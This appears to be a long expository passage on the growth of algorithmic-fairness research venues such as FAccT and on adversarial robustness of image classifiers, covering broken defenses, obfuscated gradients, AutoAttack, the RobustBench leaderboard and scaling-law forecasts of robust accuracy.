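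Counts that cover several venues depend heavily on how researchers search. In *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022), Fabris, Messina and colleagues searched paper titles from seven conferences and more than twenty workshops for words such as "fair", "bias" and "parity", then discarded papers that used these words in another sense. They found 558 articles from 2014 to June 2021. This total includes papers from specialist fairness conferences as well as NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, but omits papers with none of the search words in their titles.

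More recent counts differ on whether the field is still growing. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found 212 fairness and bias papers at six conferences in 2023, 408 in 2024 and 462 in 2025. Shrestha, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Whose fairness?*, collected 692 papers on AI bias from several databases and found almost no growth over the same years, with 145 papers in 2023, 154 in 2024 and 156 in 2025. They chose papers partly by following citations, which tends to miss the newest work, so the plateau may not be real. Stanford HAI's count may include papers that mention bias only in passing, because it relies on a keyword search.

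Stanford HAI's *2022 AI Index Report* called fairness "firmly embedded as a mainstream research topic". A later edition groups fairness with privacy, transparency and safety as "responsible AI", and reports that this group's share of papers at NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR has held steady at about 8% since 2019. The later figures support the 2022 judgment, although safety and security papers now outnumber fairness papers within the group.

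### A separate conference

By 2018 the FAT/ML workshop had run for over four years, and similar workshops existed for recommender systems and language processing. Their organizers jointly started the FAT* conference. Benthall explains in "Critical reflections on FAT* 2018" that the asterisk, a wildcard in computing, promised a wider range than any of the workshops. The first meeting took place at New York University's law school on February 23 and 24, 2018. In a press release before the event, the conference said it expected over 450 people for a program of only 17 peer-reviewed papers and six tutorials. It joined the ACM, the main professional society for computing, in 2019 and took its present name, ACM FAccT, after the 2020 meeting.

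The program committee gave two best-paper awards in the first year, which suggests the organizers expected to need two standards for judging papers. The award for a focused technical contribution went to a study of how much accuracy a classifier must give up to be fair. The award for interdisciplinary technical work went to a case study of a tool that helps child protection staff in Pennsylvania decide which reports to investigate.

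PMLR's *Proceedings of the 1st Conference on Fairness, Accountability and Transparency* also included *Gender Shades*, by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru. They tested three commercial programs that guess a person's gender from a photograph. The programms made errors on up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women and at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men. Journalists had brought the COMPAS problem to researchers, but this time the story reached journalists from researchers. Anyone could follow its simple comparison of error rates, as they could the altered photographs in robustness research.

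AIES, a specialist conference on AI, ethics and society, also began in 2018. By 2021, it and FAccT had published 535 papers between them, according to *The Forgotten Margins of AI Ethics* (Birhane, Ruane and colleagues, 2022). FORC, a smaller symposium for theorists on the foundations of responsible computing, followed in 2020.

### Two literatures

Dolata and colleagues reviewed the research on fairness and found two broad approaches. Researchers who take the technical approach define fairness mathematically and build the definition into an algorithm as a constraint or a goal. Those who take the social approach see fairness as something that people keep renegotiating, and study the institutions that use the algorithm as well as the algorithm itself. With COMPAS, a technical researcher might look for scores with more equal error rates, while a social researcher might ask why the base rates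 differ, how policing affects the arrest records, or whether courts should use risk scores at all.

The technical approach dominates the main tracks. FAccT began close to that approach but has moved away from it. Laufer and colleagues examined the conference's 224 papers from 2018 to 2021 and found that 69% dealt with fairness and 61% came broadly from science and engineering. Papers from law, social science and ethics became more prominent over the period. FAccT (2026) reports that only 32 of that year's 325 accepted papers focused mainly on system development and deployment. Another 78 were mainly about people's experiences and interactions with AI systems, 40 about power and practice, 30 about law and policy, and 30 about normative questions. The largest group, 115 papers, covered evaluation, which can be as technical as anything at NeurIPS, so the split is far from complete.

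Some of the social researchers think the technical literature does harm. Birhane and colleagues argue that treating fairness as an abstract statistic draws attention away from the people whom a system injures. In their view, "debiasing" a dataset can create the illusion that the problem is solved and so discourage work on its causes. They also conclude that most papers at the specialist venues, FAccT and AIES, gave only shallow attention to marginalized groups. Either side can cite the impossibility theorem, which shows that careful mathematics can settle a confused argument but cannot determine which fairness criterion to use.

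### Was a separate venue a good idea?

Laufer and colleagues, several of whom were active in FAccT, sent questions about the conference to 918 authors, reviewers and organizers. Only 60 replied, and none described themselves as conservative or libertarian, so the answers are more useful as a source of arguments than as a measure of opinion.

The respondents' best argument for the conference was contact between disciplines. They gave FAccT an average of 3.95 out of 5 for how far it had exposed its members to ideas from other fields. A separate venue can also adopt rules that suit people outside computer science. FAccT lets authors present a paper without publishing it in the proceedings, which matters to scholars whose own fields expect a journal article or a book. In 2026 it added a revise-and-resubmit decision, and it eventually accepted 216 of the 304 papers that received one. A legal analysis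 of risk scores that reports no experiments would be harder to get accepted at NeurIPS.

But bringing the disciplines together made reviewing harder. The respondents rated the effect of mixed backgrounds on the quality of peer review at only 3.11 on average, and in 2026 the program chairs still described consistent reviewing across disciplines as a challenge. Some respondents complained of open disdain for engineers, and others said the papers contained too much criticism and too little building. Respondents also rated FAccT's work on algorithms fairly high for intellectual merit but lower for its effect on society.

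Another worry was that FAccT might isolate researchers who care about social values from the rest of computer science. But the number of fairness papers at NeurIPS more than doubled in 2019, and they kept their share of the conference afterwards. Responsible-AI papers made up about 8% of the NeurIPS main track in 2025, or roughly 420 papers, more than FAccT accepted on all subjects in 2026.

The counts don't rule out a subtler kind of isolation, in which technical papers stay in the main tracks and their critics go elsewhere. Some of Laufer and colleagues' respondents wanted FAccT to sort papers into separate reviewing pools by discipline. Another objected that authors would then hear only from people with the same training. This is already nearly the case at NeurIPS and ICML, where most reviewers of fairness papers are machine learning researchers. They can check whether a method equalizes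 error rates but may have no special knowledge of the courts or banks that would use it.

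## Why did robustness research need a leaderboard, and how does RobustBench work?

A robust accuracy figure is only as reliable as the attack used to measure it. Between 2017 and 2020, researchers published many defenses with high scores, and other researchers kept finding stronger attacks that lowered those scores, often to zero. RobustBench replaced each team's choice of attack with a common one.

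### Ten detectors

By 2017, so few defenses worked that some researchers were trying to detect and reject adversarial examples instead of classifying them correctly. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) tested ten detectors from seven papers, each against three kinds of attacker: one who did not know about the detector, one who knew its design but not its learned weights, and one who knew everything.

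Six of the ten defenses did much worse than their inventors had believed, even against an attacker who did not know about them, because Carlini and Wagner used a stronger attack than the inventors had. All ten failed against an attacker with full knowledge. Five added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple images.

One team had trained a network to put adversarial pictures in an extra category. The network caught 98.5% of altered digits when the attacker ignored that category. When Carlini and Wagner accounted for the category, their attack succeeded every time, with changes only about 10% larger than those needed to fool an undefended network. The best detector ran the network many times with random parts switched off and rejected any picture if the answers varied. On color photographs, it forced the attacker to make changes about five times as large, but people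 still could not see them.

Carlini and Wagner had to rebuild seven of the ten detectors because their inventors did not release the code, even when asked. They also warned that a higher score on one benchmark is a useful result in itself elsewhere in machine learning, but in security research a defense has to work against attackers who have studied it.

### Hidden gradients

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined the nine defenses from ICLR 2018 that claimed to withstand an attacker with full knowledge but offered no mathematical proof. Seven of them depended on hiding their gradients. The paper's attacks defeated six of these seven completely and one partly.

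An attack such as projected gradient descent repeatedly changes an input in the direction that increases the classifier's loss. Adversarial training aims to make the classifier more robust by lowering the maximum loss an attack can reach. But a defender can also leave that maximum unchanged and make the loss rise in wide, flat steps. The attack then finds no gradient to follow and stops, although inputs with high loss still exist.

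Suppose a defense rounds every number in a picture to the nearest tenth before passing it to the classifier. A tiny change to the picture usually disappears in the rounding, so the gradient is zero and the attack has no direction to follow. But the 8/255 limit lets an attacker raise a value from 0.44 to 0.47, which changes the rounded value from 0.4 to 0.5, so the rounding makes the attacker's change about three times larger. To find which values to raise, the attacker can calculate the gradient as if there were no rounding.

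Athalye and colleagues generalized this trick as backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). The attacker runs the picture through the complete defense, but replaces the troublesome part with a similar smooth function when calculating the gradient. This gradient is slightly wrong, so the attack may need more steps, but following it usually still increases the model's loss.

Other defenses used randomness to obscure their gradients. One randomly resized and padded each image before classifying it. Its inventors reported 32.8% accuracy under their strongest attack and wrote that an attack covering many more of the random choices would be "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues averaged the gradient over random draws and reduced the accuracy to zero.

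Hiding gradients can even weaken a network. A defense called thermometer encoding replaced each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros, so 0.66 became 1111110000. Its inventors combined it with adversarial training and reported about 80% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. Athalye and colleagues reduced this to 30%, well below the 47% they measured for Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training alone. The encoding had also weakened the attack used in training, so the network had learned only from easy examples.

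Adversarial training was the only approach whose claims held up under attack. The two defenses that did not mask gradients were Mądry and colleagues' method and a variant of it with a much more modest claim.

### Rules of evidence

In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019), nine researchers, among them Goodfellow and Mądry, set out how to test a defense. Their main recommendations were:

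- **State a precise threat model.** Otherwise no experiment could prove the claim wrong. The inventors should assume that the attacker knows how the defense works. They may keep something secret only if it is easy to replace and hard to extract, like an encryption key.
- **Try to break the defense with adaptive attacks.** Existing attacks with their default settings are not enough, because their inventors tuned them against older defenses.
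- **Check that the attacks work properly.** Many small steps should succeed more often than one large step, and larger changes more often than smaller ones. An attack that uses gradients should beat one that does not. If the attacker may change the picture as much as they like, accuracy should fall to the level of guessing. A failure on any of these checks suggests hidden gradients or a faulty attack.
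- **Count the worst result for each picture.** If two attacks each fool 30 of 100 pictures, but not the same 30, robust accuracy is 40% and not 70%.
- **Release the code and the trained model.** Athalye and colleagues had spent five times as long rebuilding the ICLR defenses as testing them.

The guidelines also require attackers who claim to have broken a defense to stay within its stated threat model. An attack that uses larger changes than the threat model allows may show that the defense has little practical value, but it does not refute the inventors' claim.

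Carlini and colleagues warned readers not to apply their checklist mechanically. A useless defense could pass every item, and some of the strongest defenses, including the one by Mądry and colleagues, did not pass them all. Reviewers therefore could not rely on the checklist alone and still had to know how to attack a defense.

### Thirteen more failures

In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues tested whether the new habits had helped. They chose thirteen defenses from recent ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS conferences, each built on a different idea, and broke all thirteen. They reported every defense they had selected, not just the ones that proved easy to break. The researchers behind twelve of the defenses confirmed the results.

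Almost no defense papers included an adaptive attack in 2017, and about a third did in 2018. Nearly all of the thirteen defense papers that Tramèr and colleagues examined included one, but the attacks were too weak. The team broke the defenses using only known techniques, applied more effectively.

The k-winners-take-all defense kept only the largest values in each layer of the network and set the rest to zero. Its inventors designed it to make gradients useless, and reported 50.0% robust accuracy when they combined it with adversarial training. Tramèr and colleagues averaged the gradient over 20,000 random points around each picture and cut the accuracy to 0.16%. Another defense took the exponential of a number and then the logarithm of the result, which gives back the original number but made the gradients numerically unstable. Removing this step was enough to break the defense.

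Tramèr and colleagues had expected one of the thirteen defenses to withstand their attacks. It used a separate detector for each category of picture, and its inventors had tested it with a sensible adaptive attack. But that attack tried to fool the detectors for all the wrong categories when it needed to fool only one. A reviewer would struggle to notice such a small error, but correcting it lowered robust accuracy from 30% to 11%.

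In *Are adversarial example defenses improving?*, Carlini (2020) suggested three reasons why defenses kept failing. Testing a defense well is difficult, especially for people without a background in security. There were too few expert reviewers for the 50 to 100 defense papers that ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS had each recently received. A researcher who has spent six months on a defense also has little reason to try hard to break it, because breaking it would leave nothing to publish.

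Carlini also complained that reviewers rejected good papers about defenses with narrow threat models and accepted papers that claimed high accuracy against every kind of attack, which were almost always wrong. Main-track acceptance was therefore poor evidence that a defense worked. A standard test could give reviewers a score that did not depend on how hard researchers had tried to break their own defense, though it could not teach them to think like attackers.

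### AutoAttack

Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, designed such a test. They observed that even authors who tried to follow the guidelines could get misleading results, and blamed the need to tune attacks by hand for every new defense. Their program, AutoAttack, runs four attacks with fixed settings:

1. **Auto-PGD with the standard loss.** This is projected gradient descent with an automatic step size. It begins with large steps to explore the allowed changes. At set checkpoints it halves the step size if fewer than three quarters of the recent steps increased the loss, or if it has stopped finding better points. It then continues from the best point so far.
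2. **Auto-PGD with a different loss.** This version tries to push the picture into each of nine wrong categories in turn. Its loss function prevents a classifier from hiding its gradients behind extreme confidence.
3. **FAB.** This attack searches for the smallest change that produces a wrong answer, whereas Auto-PGD looks for the most damaging change within the limit.
4. **Square Attack.** This attack makes random changes and keeps those that help. It never uses gradients, so hiding them does not stop it.

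The second attack needs a new loss because the standard one is sensitive to the scale of a classifier's scores. A classifier gives each category a score and converts the scores into probabilities. If it gives a picture of a cat 5 for "cat", 3 for "dog" and 1 for "truck", the probability of "cat" is 87%. Multiplying every score by 1,000 would not change any of the classifier's decisions. But the probability of "cat" would be so close to 100% that the computer would round the gradient of the standard loss to zero, and the attack would stall.

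Croce and Hein's loss avoids this by dividing one difference between scores by another. In its basic form it is

loss = −(*z*ᵧ − *z*ₒ) / (*z*₁ − *z*₃),

where *z*ᵧ is the score of the correct category, *z*ₒ is the highest score among the others, and *z*₁ and *z*₃ are the highest and third-highest scores overall. For the cat, the loss is −(5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = −0.5, and it is still −0.5 after the multiplication. It becomes positive only when the classifier gives a wrong answer. On one published model, Auto-PGD with the standard loss left the accuracy at 79.7%, while the version with the new loss cut it to 41.2%.

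AutoAttack counts a picture as correctly classified only if all four of its attacks fail. Croce and Hein ran it on more than 50 models from 35 papers, most of them from leading conferences. For all but one of the 49 models without random components, it gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper reported. The gap was more than 10 percentage points for 13 of these models and more than 30 points for eight. For the one exception, AutoAttack's result was within 0.03 points of the published figure, which came from an attack that required much more computation.

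The test also changed the ranking of the defenses. Among the CIFAR-10 models tested at 8/255, the two with the highest published scores, 68.7% and 66.9%, fell to 36.5% and 26.9%. Mądry and colleagues' older model, with a published score of 47.0%, beat both with 44.0%. The most robust model had the third-highest published score and fell only from 62.5% to 59.5%. Researchers who relied on the published scores to choose which idea to build on would probably have chosen badly.

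Croce and Hein presented AutoAttack as a minimum test for any new defense, and they agreed with Tramèr and colleagues that passing a fixed test was not enough. Tramèr and colleagues argued that no automatic tool could be sufficient, because for any given attack someone can build a useless defense that stops it. AutoAttack had been tested on four of the thirteen defenses they studied, and on two of those four it succeeded only partly, while their own attacks succeeded completely. It also could not test defenses that detect and reject adversarial examples.

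### How RobustBench works

In *RobustBench*, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) introduced a public leaderboard based on AutoAttack. An earlier website, RobustML, had collected authors' claims and relied on volunteers to test them, but too few came forward. RobustBench tests every entry automatically and invites volunteers to improve on that test. Croce and colleagues published the leaderboard at NeurIPS 2021, in the datasets and benchmarks track rather than the main track.

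RobustBench ranks image classifiers on the standard datasets CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. An attacker may change each pixel value by at most 8/255 on the two CIFAR datasets and 4/255 on ImageNet. Separate rankings cover attacks limited by the total size of the change, and natural image damage, which involves no attacker.

The organizers exclude three kinds of defense from the leaderboard:

- **Classifiers whose gradients are zero for most inputs**, such as those that round their inputs. Three of AutoAttack's four attacks rely on gradients and would have nothing to follow, and an attack like BPDA needs a substitute function chosen by hand for each defense.
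- **Classifiers with random components.** Randomness makes gradients unreliable, and the same picture may get different answers on different runs, so even the meaning of robust accuracy changes.
- **Classifiers that solve an optimization problem for every picture** before giving an answer. Calculating a gradient through all the rounds of this process is very difficult or expensive.

Croce and colleagues acknowledged that these rules could bias the leaderboard by excluding defenses that might work. They accepted this to keep the ranking reliable, and promised to relax the rules if someone found a dependable standard test for such defenses. The rules suit adversarial training, which changes how a network learns but usually produces an ordinary network that AutoAttack can test.

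To enter a model, researchers must have a public paper describing their method and share the trained model with the organizers, who run AutoAttack on it themselves. Researchers who have not yet shared the model can submit their own AutoAttack result, but the organizers mark it as unverified and may later remove it.

The organizers added a warning to AutoAttack after it overestimated the robust accuracy of a k-winners-take-all model. The model's inventors had reported 52.4%, and AutoAttack found 18.5%. But Square Attack had lowered accuracy by more than 10 points after the gradient attacks had finished, a sign of hidden gradients. When the organizers ran Square Attack from 30 starting points instead of one, accuracy fell to 7.4%. The warning now appears whenever Square Attack lowers accuracy by more than 0.2 points after the gradient attacks.

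Anyone can submit the result of a stronger attack, and the organizers particularly encourage adaptive attacks on flagged models. The website shows both the AutoAttack score and the lowest score from any attack, and ranks models by the lower one.

RobustBench also offers many of its models for download in its Model Zoo, which held more than 80 by 2021. A researcher can load one with two lines of code, whereas Carlini and Wagner had to rebuild most of the ten detectors they tested. The collection helps people who design attacks, too. They had often tested new attacks on the same two well-known defenses, and risked tuning their methods to the peculiarities of those models.

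### What a fixed test can certify

*MeanSparse* (Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2024) proposed a small addition to adversarially trained networks. A network processes a picture through many channels, each responding to a particular kind of feature. The method calculates each channel's average value over the training pictures, then replaces any value close to that average with the average itself. If a channel's average is 2.0 and the method replaces values within 0.2 of it, then 1.9 and 2.1 both become 2.0, while 2.3 stays the same.

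They reasoned that small variations around the average carry little information about the picture but give an attacker something to exploit. They noted that the gradient through this step is zero inside the band, which would interfere with training, so they added the step after training. But a zero gradient can interfere with an attack in the same way. They also tried several widths for the band and chose the one with the best measured robustness that didn't reduce ordinary accuracy. Such a search can favor a width that blocks the attacks used for measurement over one that makes the network more robust.

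As of April 2026, the CIFAR-10 leaderboard on RobustBench included two models with the addition, alongside the models they were built on:

| Model | AutoAttack score | Lowest known score |
|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-94-16 | 73.71% | 73.71% |
| The same model with MeanSparse | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| RaWideResNet-70-16 | 71.07% | 71.07% |
| The same model with MeanSparse | 72.08% | 68.94% |

Under AutoAttack, the addition appeared to protect 157 more of CIFAR-10's 10,000 test pictures on the stronger model. An adaptive attack combining Auto-PGD with BPDA fooled the modified model on another 218, leaving it with 61 fewer correct answers than the original. On the other model, the apparent gain of about one percentage point became a loss of more than two.

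The warning flag appears to have missed both cases. It is triggered when Square Attack succeeds where the gradient attacks fail, so it can't detect a problem when all four attacks miss the same pictures. It did mark another defense on the leaderboard, which used a type of network called a neural ODE and scored 71.28% under AutoAttack. Adversarial examples made for the defense's underlying model reduced its accuracy to 64.20%, below the underlying model's own 66.56%.

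The adaptive attack removed the evidence that MeanSparse improves robustness, but these figures do not prove that it makes a network less robust. Attacks give only upper limits on robust accuracy, which is at most 73.71% for the stronger original model and at most 73.10% for its modified version, so either could be more robust.

AutoAttack can therefore show that a defense is weak much more firmly than it can show that one is strong. Anyone can confirm a failure it finds by running the classifier on the adversarial example, but a high score means only that these four attacks did not succeed within the stated limit. Croce and colleagues cautioned that a good result does not guarantee safety in real use.

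A mathematical proof can supply the missing lower limit. For one network trained on handwritten digits, Croce and Hein cite a proof that robust accuracy is at least 93.32% with changes of up to 0.3, and AutoAttack's results show that it is no more than 93.96%. The true figure must lie between the two, whatever attacks people invent later. But the proof covers only the test pictures, and on harder images, networks with such guarantees can have low accuracy even without an attack. The CIFAR-10 leaderboard includes a network with a proven robust accuracy of 32.24% and an AutoAttack score of 32.64%, but it classifies only 44.73% of unaltered pictures correctly.

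## What did years of competition on RobustBench achieve?

Between 2018 and 2024, the highest robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at the 8/255 limit rose from 44.04% to 73.71%. The table shows the main steps. Each model's score is the lowest that any known attack has produced for it on RobustBench. The last column gives each gain as a share of the pictures that the previous record holder got wrong.

| Date | Main change | Record | Gain (points) | Failures removed |
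|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training | 44.04% | | |
| Mid-2019 | A new training loss, TRADES | 53.08% | 9.04 | 16% |
| Late 2019 | Extra unlabeled pictures | 59.53% | 6.45 | 14% |
| October 2020 | A larger network and retuned training | 65.87% | 6.34 | 16% |
| 2023 | Synthetic pictures from a better generator | 70.69% | 4.82 | 14% |
| 2024 | More synthetic pictures and a larger network | 73.71% | 3.02 | 10% |

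The table leaves out some smaller steps, such as 66.56% in March 2021 and 71.07% later in 2023. Most steps removed about a seventh of the remaining failures, but the time between steps grew. The record rose by almost 22 points in the two and a half years to October 2020, and by about 8 points in the nearly four years after that.

The leaderboard could have contributed only to the later gains. Croce and colleagues first described it in October 2020, the same month another team reached 65.87%. By then, researchers had made nearly three quarters of the total gain. They were already competing on the same pictures with the same limit, though without a common attack.

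Progress was slower on CIFAR-100, which has 100 categories instead of ten. The best score on RobustBench was 36.88% in October 2020 and 42.66% in 2023, and no later entry has beaten it.

### Have the gains stopped?

In April 2026, the newest CIFAR-10 entries on the leaderboard dated from 2024. In July, *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) found no newer entries. Either researchers have stopped submitting models or the organizers have stopped adding them, but neither would prove that progress has stopped.

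*Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (Wang, 2026) reports a further gain outside the leaderboard. The last layer of a classifier usually scores each category by multiplying the picture's features by a set of weights. Wang added a step that instead chooses the category whose typical features are closest to the picture's. This raised the 2024 record holder's robust accuracy from 74.1% to 76.4% but lowered its accuracy on unaltered pictures from 93.7% to 91.9%.

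It is too early to treat 76.4% as the new record. Wang acknowledges that the extra step hides gradients, and therefore designed special attacks to test it. Those attacks left the unmodified model's accuracy at 74.1%, slightly above the 73.71% that AutoAttack found, so they may be somewhat too weak. MeanSparse also appeared to set a record until an adaptive attack erased its gain.

Other researchers still use the benchmark without trying to beat the record. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) tests small additions to modest networks. One rival method it compares against, also from 2026, scores 48.10% under AutoAttack, lower than the 53.08% of the 2019 TRADES model with the same architecture. Such a comparison can show whether an addition helps a particular network.

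One likely reason why few people try is the amount of computation required. The model that set the 2024 record took more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations to train. *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness* (Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues, 2023) observes that the best models often come from industry labs with large computing budgets.

### What produced the gains?

Sven Gowal and colleagues, who set the October 2020 record, entered several versions of their model, which allow a fairly clean comparison of the effects of extra data and network size. All are WideResNets, a family of image networks named by depth and width. The largest, WideResNet-70-16, scored 57.14% after training only on CIFAR-10's own 50,000 training pictures and 65.87% with extra ones. The much smaller WideResNet-28-10 scored 62.76% with the extra pictures. The extra data therefore raised the large network's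 score by almost nine points, while the larger size added about three.

Debenedetti and colleagues investigated the same question by training 320 models. They varied the network's size, the training loss, the number of attack steps during training and several other settings, and trained some networks with a million synthetic pictures from a generative model that had learned to imitate CIFAR-10. They then fitted a statistical model to predict robust accuracy from the settings, and found that synthetic data, training loss and network size were the most useful predictors.

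The two losses they compared were Mądry and colleagues' original and TRADES, which is

*L*(*f*(*x*), *y*) + β · max over δ of *KL*(*f*(*x*), *f*(*x* + δ)).

The first term penalizes wrong answers on the unaltered picture. The second penalizes the network if an allowed change δ alters its answer, with *KL* measuring how far apart the two sets of category probabilities are. β sets the balance between the two terms. The choice of loss made a large difference without synthetic pictures, but it mattered less, and network size mattered more, when they were used.

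Debenedetti and colleagues present the importance of these three factors as a hypothesis. They are right to be cautious, because such a ranking depends on which options they tried, and they tried only one quantity of synthetic data. But the leaderboard gives the hypothesis some support. Its scores for WideResNet-28-10 rose from 59.53% in 2019 to 67.73% in 2024, and the later model was trained on 20 million synthetic images.

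None of this required a new principle of defense. Croce and colleagues noted in their first survey of the leaderboard that the top entries were still variants of adversarial training, with improvements such as extra data and averaged weights. The 2024 record holder is also a variant of adversarial training.

Some of the training recipes are also hard to reproduce. Debenedetti and colleagues followed one that Gowal's team published in 2021 with a score of 63.58%, but reached only 59.92%, even after checking the original code. The difference is larger than the gain that set the 2024 record. RobustBench's organizers test finished models, so they can confirm a model's score without knowing whether others could train a similar one.

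### How far could more computing go?

Debenedetti and colleagues also measured how robust accuracy grew with the computation used in training. They took the best model at each level of computation and fitted a power law:

accuracy = *C* × (computation)^0.01.

With this exponent, ten times as much computation multiplies accuracy by 10^0.01, or about 1.023. A model with 60% robust accuracy would reach 61.4%, and only 62.8% with a hundred times as much computation.

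The formula cannot support a long forecast. Taken literally, it implies that going from 60% to 70% would require about 5 million times as much computation. But its exponent, rounded to 0.01, could be anywhere from 0.005 to 0.015, which puts the multiple between about 29,000 and about 25 trillion. The researchers fitted the formula to only a hundredfold range of computation, and it accounted for 76% of the variation. It also describes only the recipes they tried, the best of which reached 60.14%. Another team had already passed 70% that year by using 50 million synthetic images from a better generator.

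Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, took the amount and quality of data into account. They trained networks with 6 million to 316 million weights on up to 100 million synthetic pictures of varying quality. For pictures of perfect quality, one of their formulas for the loss is

*L* = *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β + *E*,

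where *N* is the number of weights, *D* is the number of training pictures, and the other letters are constants fitted to the results. The first term shrinks as the network grows, and the second as the data grow. *E* is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large network and unlimited data.

According to the formulas, the previous record holder was too large for the amount of data it was trained on. Bartoldson and colleagues used the same amount of computation to train a network with 79 million weights instead of 267 million on more images, which raised robust accuracy from 70.69% to 71.59%. They then used more computation and 300 million synthetic images, 6,000 times the size of CIFAR-10's training set, to reach 73.71%.

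They also predicted that robust accuracy would level off near 90% however much computing anyone used. Matching human performance would take about 10³⁰ operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading AI chips of the time. That is about a billion times the computation used to set their own record, so the exact figure is very uncertain. A second formula gave a similar value for *E*, which makes the plateau somewhat more credible, but both formulas depend on researchers continuing to train networks in much the same way.

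### When the picture no longer matches its label

Accuracy might level off because some attacked pictures no longer match their labels. The 8/255 limit rests on the assumption that such small changes never alter the correct category. Bartoldson and colleagues tested this assumption on the 2,629 pictures that their record model got wrong under AutoAttack. Three members of the team and GPT-4 tried to classify each one. The team counted a picture as valid if two of the four chose the correct category, or if one person did so with high confidence.

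By this standard, 727 of the pictures were invalid. In about 39% of these, most of the human raters made the same mistake as the network, because the attack had made the picture look like a different object. The rest showed no clear object. The raters' accuracy was about 25% higher on the unaltered versions, so poor picture quality does not explain most of the invalid pictures.

If the raters had recognized all 7,371 pictures that the network classified correctly, their average accuracy on the whole test would be 90.46%. This is close to the predicted plateau, but it is weak support for the prediction because the three raters were not independent of the study and never saw those 7,371 pictures.

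The result still affects what score classifiers should aim for. A classifier that labeled every picture as people do would be marked wrong on the invalid ones, so it could not score 100%. To score above about 93%, a classifier would have to label some pictures "horse" when people see another animal or nothing recognizable, so competition for those last points would reward matching labels that no longer fit the pictures.

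The flaw explains only part of today's failures. People could still recognize 1,902 of the 2,629 pictures, or 72%. When Bartoldson and colleagues removed the invalid ones from the test, their model scored 79.49%, compared with an estimated 96.46% for people. They had looked for invalid pictures only among the model's mistakes, so removing them could only raise its score. An attack on a different network might also make different pictures invalid, so removing a fixed list would not fully repair the test.

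Comparing defenses at a single limit is also a problem, because a defense that does best at one limit may not do best at another, or under another way of measuring the change. *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective* (2020) argues that researchers should choose the limit to suit the data and compare defenses across a range of sizes.

### The cost in ordinary accuracy

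Adversarial training usually makes a classifier less accurate on unaltered images. Researchers report the remaining accuracy but seldom how much was lost, so Bunzel compared all 186 robust models on RobustBench with ordinary models.

| Test | Robust models | Mean accuracy without attack | Points behind the best ordinary model | Points behind a similar architecture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 per value | 98 | 87.49% | 12.01 | 7.59 |
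| CIFAR-10, limit on total change | 20 | 91.79% | 7.71 | 3.50 |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 per value | 38 | 66.61% | 29.47 | 17.47 |
| ImageNet, 4/255 per value | 30 | 73.12% | 17.88 | 8.52 |

The last column shows how much adversarial training reduces accuracy better than a comparison with the best ordinary models, which often have newer designs and more training data. It is still approximate, because for about half of the robust models Bunzel could not find a score for an ordinary model with the same architecture and used one with a related architecture.

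On CIFAR-10, the loss of accuracy on unaltered pictures has shrunk as the record for robust accuracy has risen. Mądry and colleagues' model classifies 87.14% of unaltered pictures correctly, the 2024 record holder 93.68%, and the best ordinary model 99.50%. On 10,000 such pictures, the record holder would therefore make 632 mistakes and the best ordinary model 50. Some teams have reduced the loss further by combining a robust network with an ordinary one, and one such combination has 95.23% ordinary accuracy and 68.06% robust accuracy.

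Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how often attackers appear. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) gives an example in a calculation by Goodfellow, a co-author. One defense made fewer mistakes than an undefended model only if attackers were present at least 7.1% of the time.

The same method gives a rough measure of what the competition achieved. Suppose that a share *p* of pictures come from attackers who stay within the 8/255 limit, and that the best ordinary model always fails on those. It is as accurate overall as the 2024 record holder when

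(1 − *p*) × 99.50 = (1 − *p*) × 93.68 + *p* × 73.71.

The newer model makes fewer mistakes than a standard model once attackers have altered more than about 7.3% of the images. For Mądry and colleagues' model the threshold is about 22%, so six years of work cut it by two thirds. The calculation assumes that attackers obey the limit on how much they may change an image, and that all mistakes are equally serious, which they rarely are. Some systems, such as one that classifies millions of holiday photographs, may never be attacked.

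### Would a real attacker obey the limit?

Gilmer and colleagues examined well over fifty papers on defenses and looked for a real system in which an attacker would need to make changes that nobody could notice. They found no convincing example.

Someone who illegally streams a boxing match has to get past software that recognizes the broadcast, but can crop the video or film a television screen because viewers don't mind. A spammer who hides an advertisement in a picture makes the picture from scratch, so it has no original to resemble. Researchers often mention an attacker who alters a stop sign to confuse self-driving cars, but knocking the sign over is easier and needs no knowledge of machine learning.

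An attacker may not need to alter pictures. In the "test set attack" described by Gilmer and colleagues, the attacker submits ordinary pictures until the classifier gets one wrong. A defense that lowers accuracy on ordinary pictures makes this attack easier. An attacker submitting random CIFAR-10 pictures would need about 16 tries on average against the 2024 record holder, compared with 200 against the best ordinary model.

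They also tested Mądry and colleagues' still unbroken network for handwritten digits. Changing only the background reduced its accuracy to zero, although people could still read every digit. In another test, they drew a line at a random position across the digit. Half the time, this caused a mistake within six attempts, and it required no knowledge of how the network worked.

The limit is a poor measure even of what people notice. Moving a whole picture sideways by one pixel is almost invisible, but it changes many pixel values by far more than 8/255. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) also cites criticism that AutoAttack's changes, which stay within the limit, are easy to detect. Detection offers limited protection, however, because detectors have a poor record against attackers who know about them.

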